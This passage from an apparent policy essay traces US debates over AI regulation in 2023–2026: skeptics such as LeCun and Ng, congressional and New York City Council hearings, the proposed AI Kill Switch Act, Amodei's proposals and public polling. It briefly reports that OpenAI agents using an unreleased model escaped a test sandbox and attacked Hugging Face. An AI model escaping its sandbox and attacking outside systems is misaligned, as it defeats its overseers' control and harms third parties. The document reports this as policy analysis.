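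Other opponents of new limits criticized the people giving the warnings. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear. A year later Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained of Amodei's "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share sale and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. LeCun said similar things about Amodei that autumn, but Moreno could have reached his view without LeCun's influence.

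The closest match to a skeptic's argument comes from a political writer. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that people wrongly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense, and that existing law with some changes can cover them. Ng told the Senate much the same in 2023. However, the main authorities Lind cites are Trump and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and had written that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Khan also wants new measures, so citing her does little to support a case against regulation. Lind is skeptical of self-regulation too, because he thinks it has mostly worked in industries that can do little harm, and this counts against the kind of accord Trump signed five days after the essay appeared.

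By 2026, the people who build the most capable systems had moved closer to Hinton's position, but the White House still asked for nothing it could enforce. This suggests that a lack of expert agreement was not what held it back. The evidence is imperfect, because LeCun and Ng still objected, and a company's chief executive is easier to accuse of self-interest than a retired professor.

### Who answered the warnings in public

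In 2023 LeCun and Ng both put their case to senators in person, but the best-documented sessions of autumn 2026 went differently. Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September and announced three speakers, all of whom worry about catastrophe. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Hinton, Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

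On 30 September, Josh Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the research group AI Futures Project, testified. In his opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), he gave a 50% chance that companies will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on. LeCun would dispute the forecast. But Hawley had wanted licensing and sided with the advocates of limits since 2023, so the hearing is weak evidence of how other senators saw the dispute.

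The New York City Council heard warnings about AI and replies to them on 5 October. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argued for slower or safer development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent senior staff, although the first three agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own...* (2026). Neither that article nor dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) names a skeptical scientist among the witnesses.

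The companies' staff gave the answers that a counter-expert might have given. Google's Alice Friend told the council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI", though she also supported a comprehensive federal framework. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, pressed the four companies, none could give a figure for the risk of a cataclysm, though Ng had offered senators a hypothetical one in 2023. Menin called the companies' answers "troubling at best".

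Menin also asked how to weigh safety against the race with China. Turner replied that the United States was probably building an adversary of its own, "misaligned AI", which could one day be more powerful than China. Turner was right to address this objection, since Trump had raised it three weeks before. But the reply returns the argument to whether people can control AI, so LeCun's disagreement matters again. Legislators who find a misaligned AI implausible will still worry about China.

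House Democrats asked for the chief executives to testify under oath in August, but as the minority party they needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei addressed Congress in an essay on 30 November. His proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review. But hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Brockman's money had helped start the campaign against Bores a year earlier. The executive Congress called that week was Nvidia's Jensen Huang, about chip sales to China.

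### What Congress is arguing about

By then several bills went further than anything Congress had considered in 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, has the clearest history. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic...* (2026), the bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

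Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but in December 2024 the House task force he co-chaired still preferred to regulate AI sector by sector. He introduced the shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The scientists were no closer to agreement in July 2026 than in December 2024, so a change in their dispute cannot explain his timing. The breach is a possible explanation, although he may already have had a draft, since two days is a short time to write a bill.

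The bill, written by an advocate of limits, might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and escaped from a test. Leaving out unreleased systems and tests is close to LeCun's distinction between products and research, though the drafters may only have wanted to avoid punishing companies for faults they find in deliberate tests.

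Senators were also considering safety rules. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that members of both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. Five days later, a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), described a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. California's SB 1047 had included a similar duty of care, but SB 53 left it out. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has set out a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

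In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than any of these. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with the same access as employees, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. To limit the speed of self-improvement, he wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. He would also let the government halt a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. A leading company was thus asking for a short, repeating version of the pause that LeCun and Ng had ridiculed in 2023.

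The midterm elections in November changed the prospects of all these plans. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly...* reported that Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". He would have had little reason to say this if he relied on LeCun's view of the danger.

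The open disagreements in Congress are mostly about power. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants to preempt only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Both disputes would continue even if LeCun and Bengio agreed about catastrophic risk.

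Trump can still veto whatever passes. Overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 members of a full House and 67 senators. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

### Did the public stop worrying?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Concern rose in the months when ChatGPT spread and the two appeals of 2023 appeared, then stayed level through two years of public argument between famous scientists.

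The leveling off of public concern makes it unlikely that the skeptics largely neutralized the scientists who call for limits. They may still have had some effect, because concern might have kept rising without them. The climate experiments suggest that dissent among scientists should lower support for action, and the long dispute over climate science left American voters divided by party. On AI, by contrast, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited.

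Support for rules was high too. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far. The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its superintelligence statement, and 64% of respondents thought that superintelligence should wait until it was proven safe or never be built. The institute was campaigning for that position, so its figure deserves less weight than Gallup's or Pew's.

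These answers are about AI in general, and people can want rules without fearing extinction. The same limitation applies to the most striking figure from 2026. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. That poll counts a voter angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill the same as one who has read Hinton. But the polls do rule out the excuse that politicians held back because scientific dissent had made voters indifferent.

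### Delay or improvement?

The case that the dispute delayed limits is strongest for 2023 and 2024. Democrats held the White House and the Senate, the extinction statement was new, and Schumer had taken up the subject. He invited both camps, and the roadmap he published with three colleagues in May 2024 left the hard questions to committees. If LeCun and Ng had backed Hinton, a senator would have found it harder to ask for more study. In California, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed legislation by a year, and the bill that followed, SB 53, left out the duty of care and the audits. Had he signed the first bill, outside auditors would have been checking OpenAI's compliance for some months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, though we can't know whether they would have noticed the weak sandbox.

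Part of this case also can't be tested with documents. A senator who decides not to write a bill because the experts disagree leaves no draft and may never tell anyone why. Process tracing relies on what people recorded, so it probably understates this kind of influence.

Even so, the lost years have other good explanations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising and the protection of personal data also failed under Schumer, despite support from both parties. None of those subjects depends on whether a superintelligent machine would obey people. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to his private forums at the time, think the secrecy left the press and the public with too little understanding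 of the proposals to demand action. They are defending their own earlier advice, but the failure of the other bills supports their view that the problem was wider than the dispute over catastrophe.

The argument that the skeptics improved proposals for limits rests on the later laws and bills. SB 1047 had no revenue test, but SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act both have one. The Kill Switch Act applies where a system cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Li, Ng and many start-ups had complained that rules for large models would hurt small developers and universities, and drafters who want limits now address that complaint in advance. Companies and investors asked for the same protection, so the skeptics can claim only part of the credit.

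Drafters have not settled Li's other complaint. Lieu's bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but a company can't shut down copies of a model whose weights it has published. If the bill advances in 2027, its sponsors will have to decide, as Wiener had to in August 2024, whether that duty ends when someone else downloads the model.
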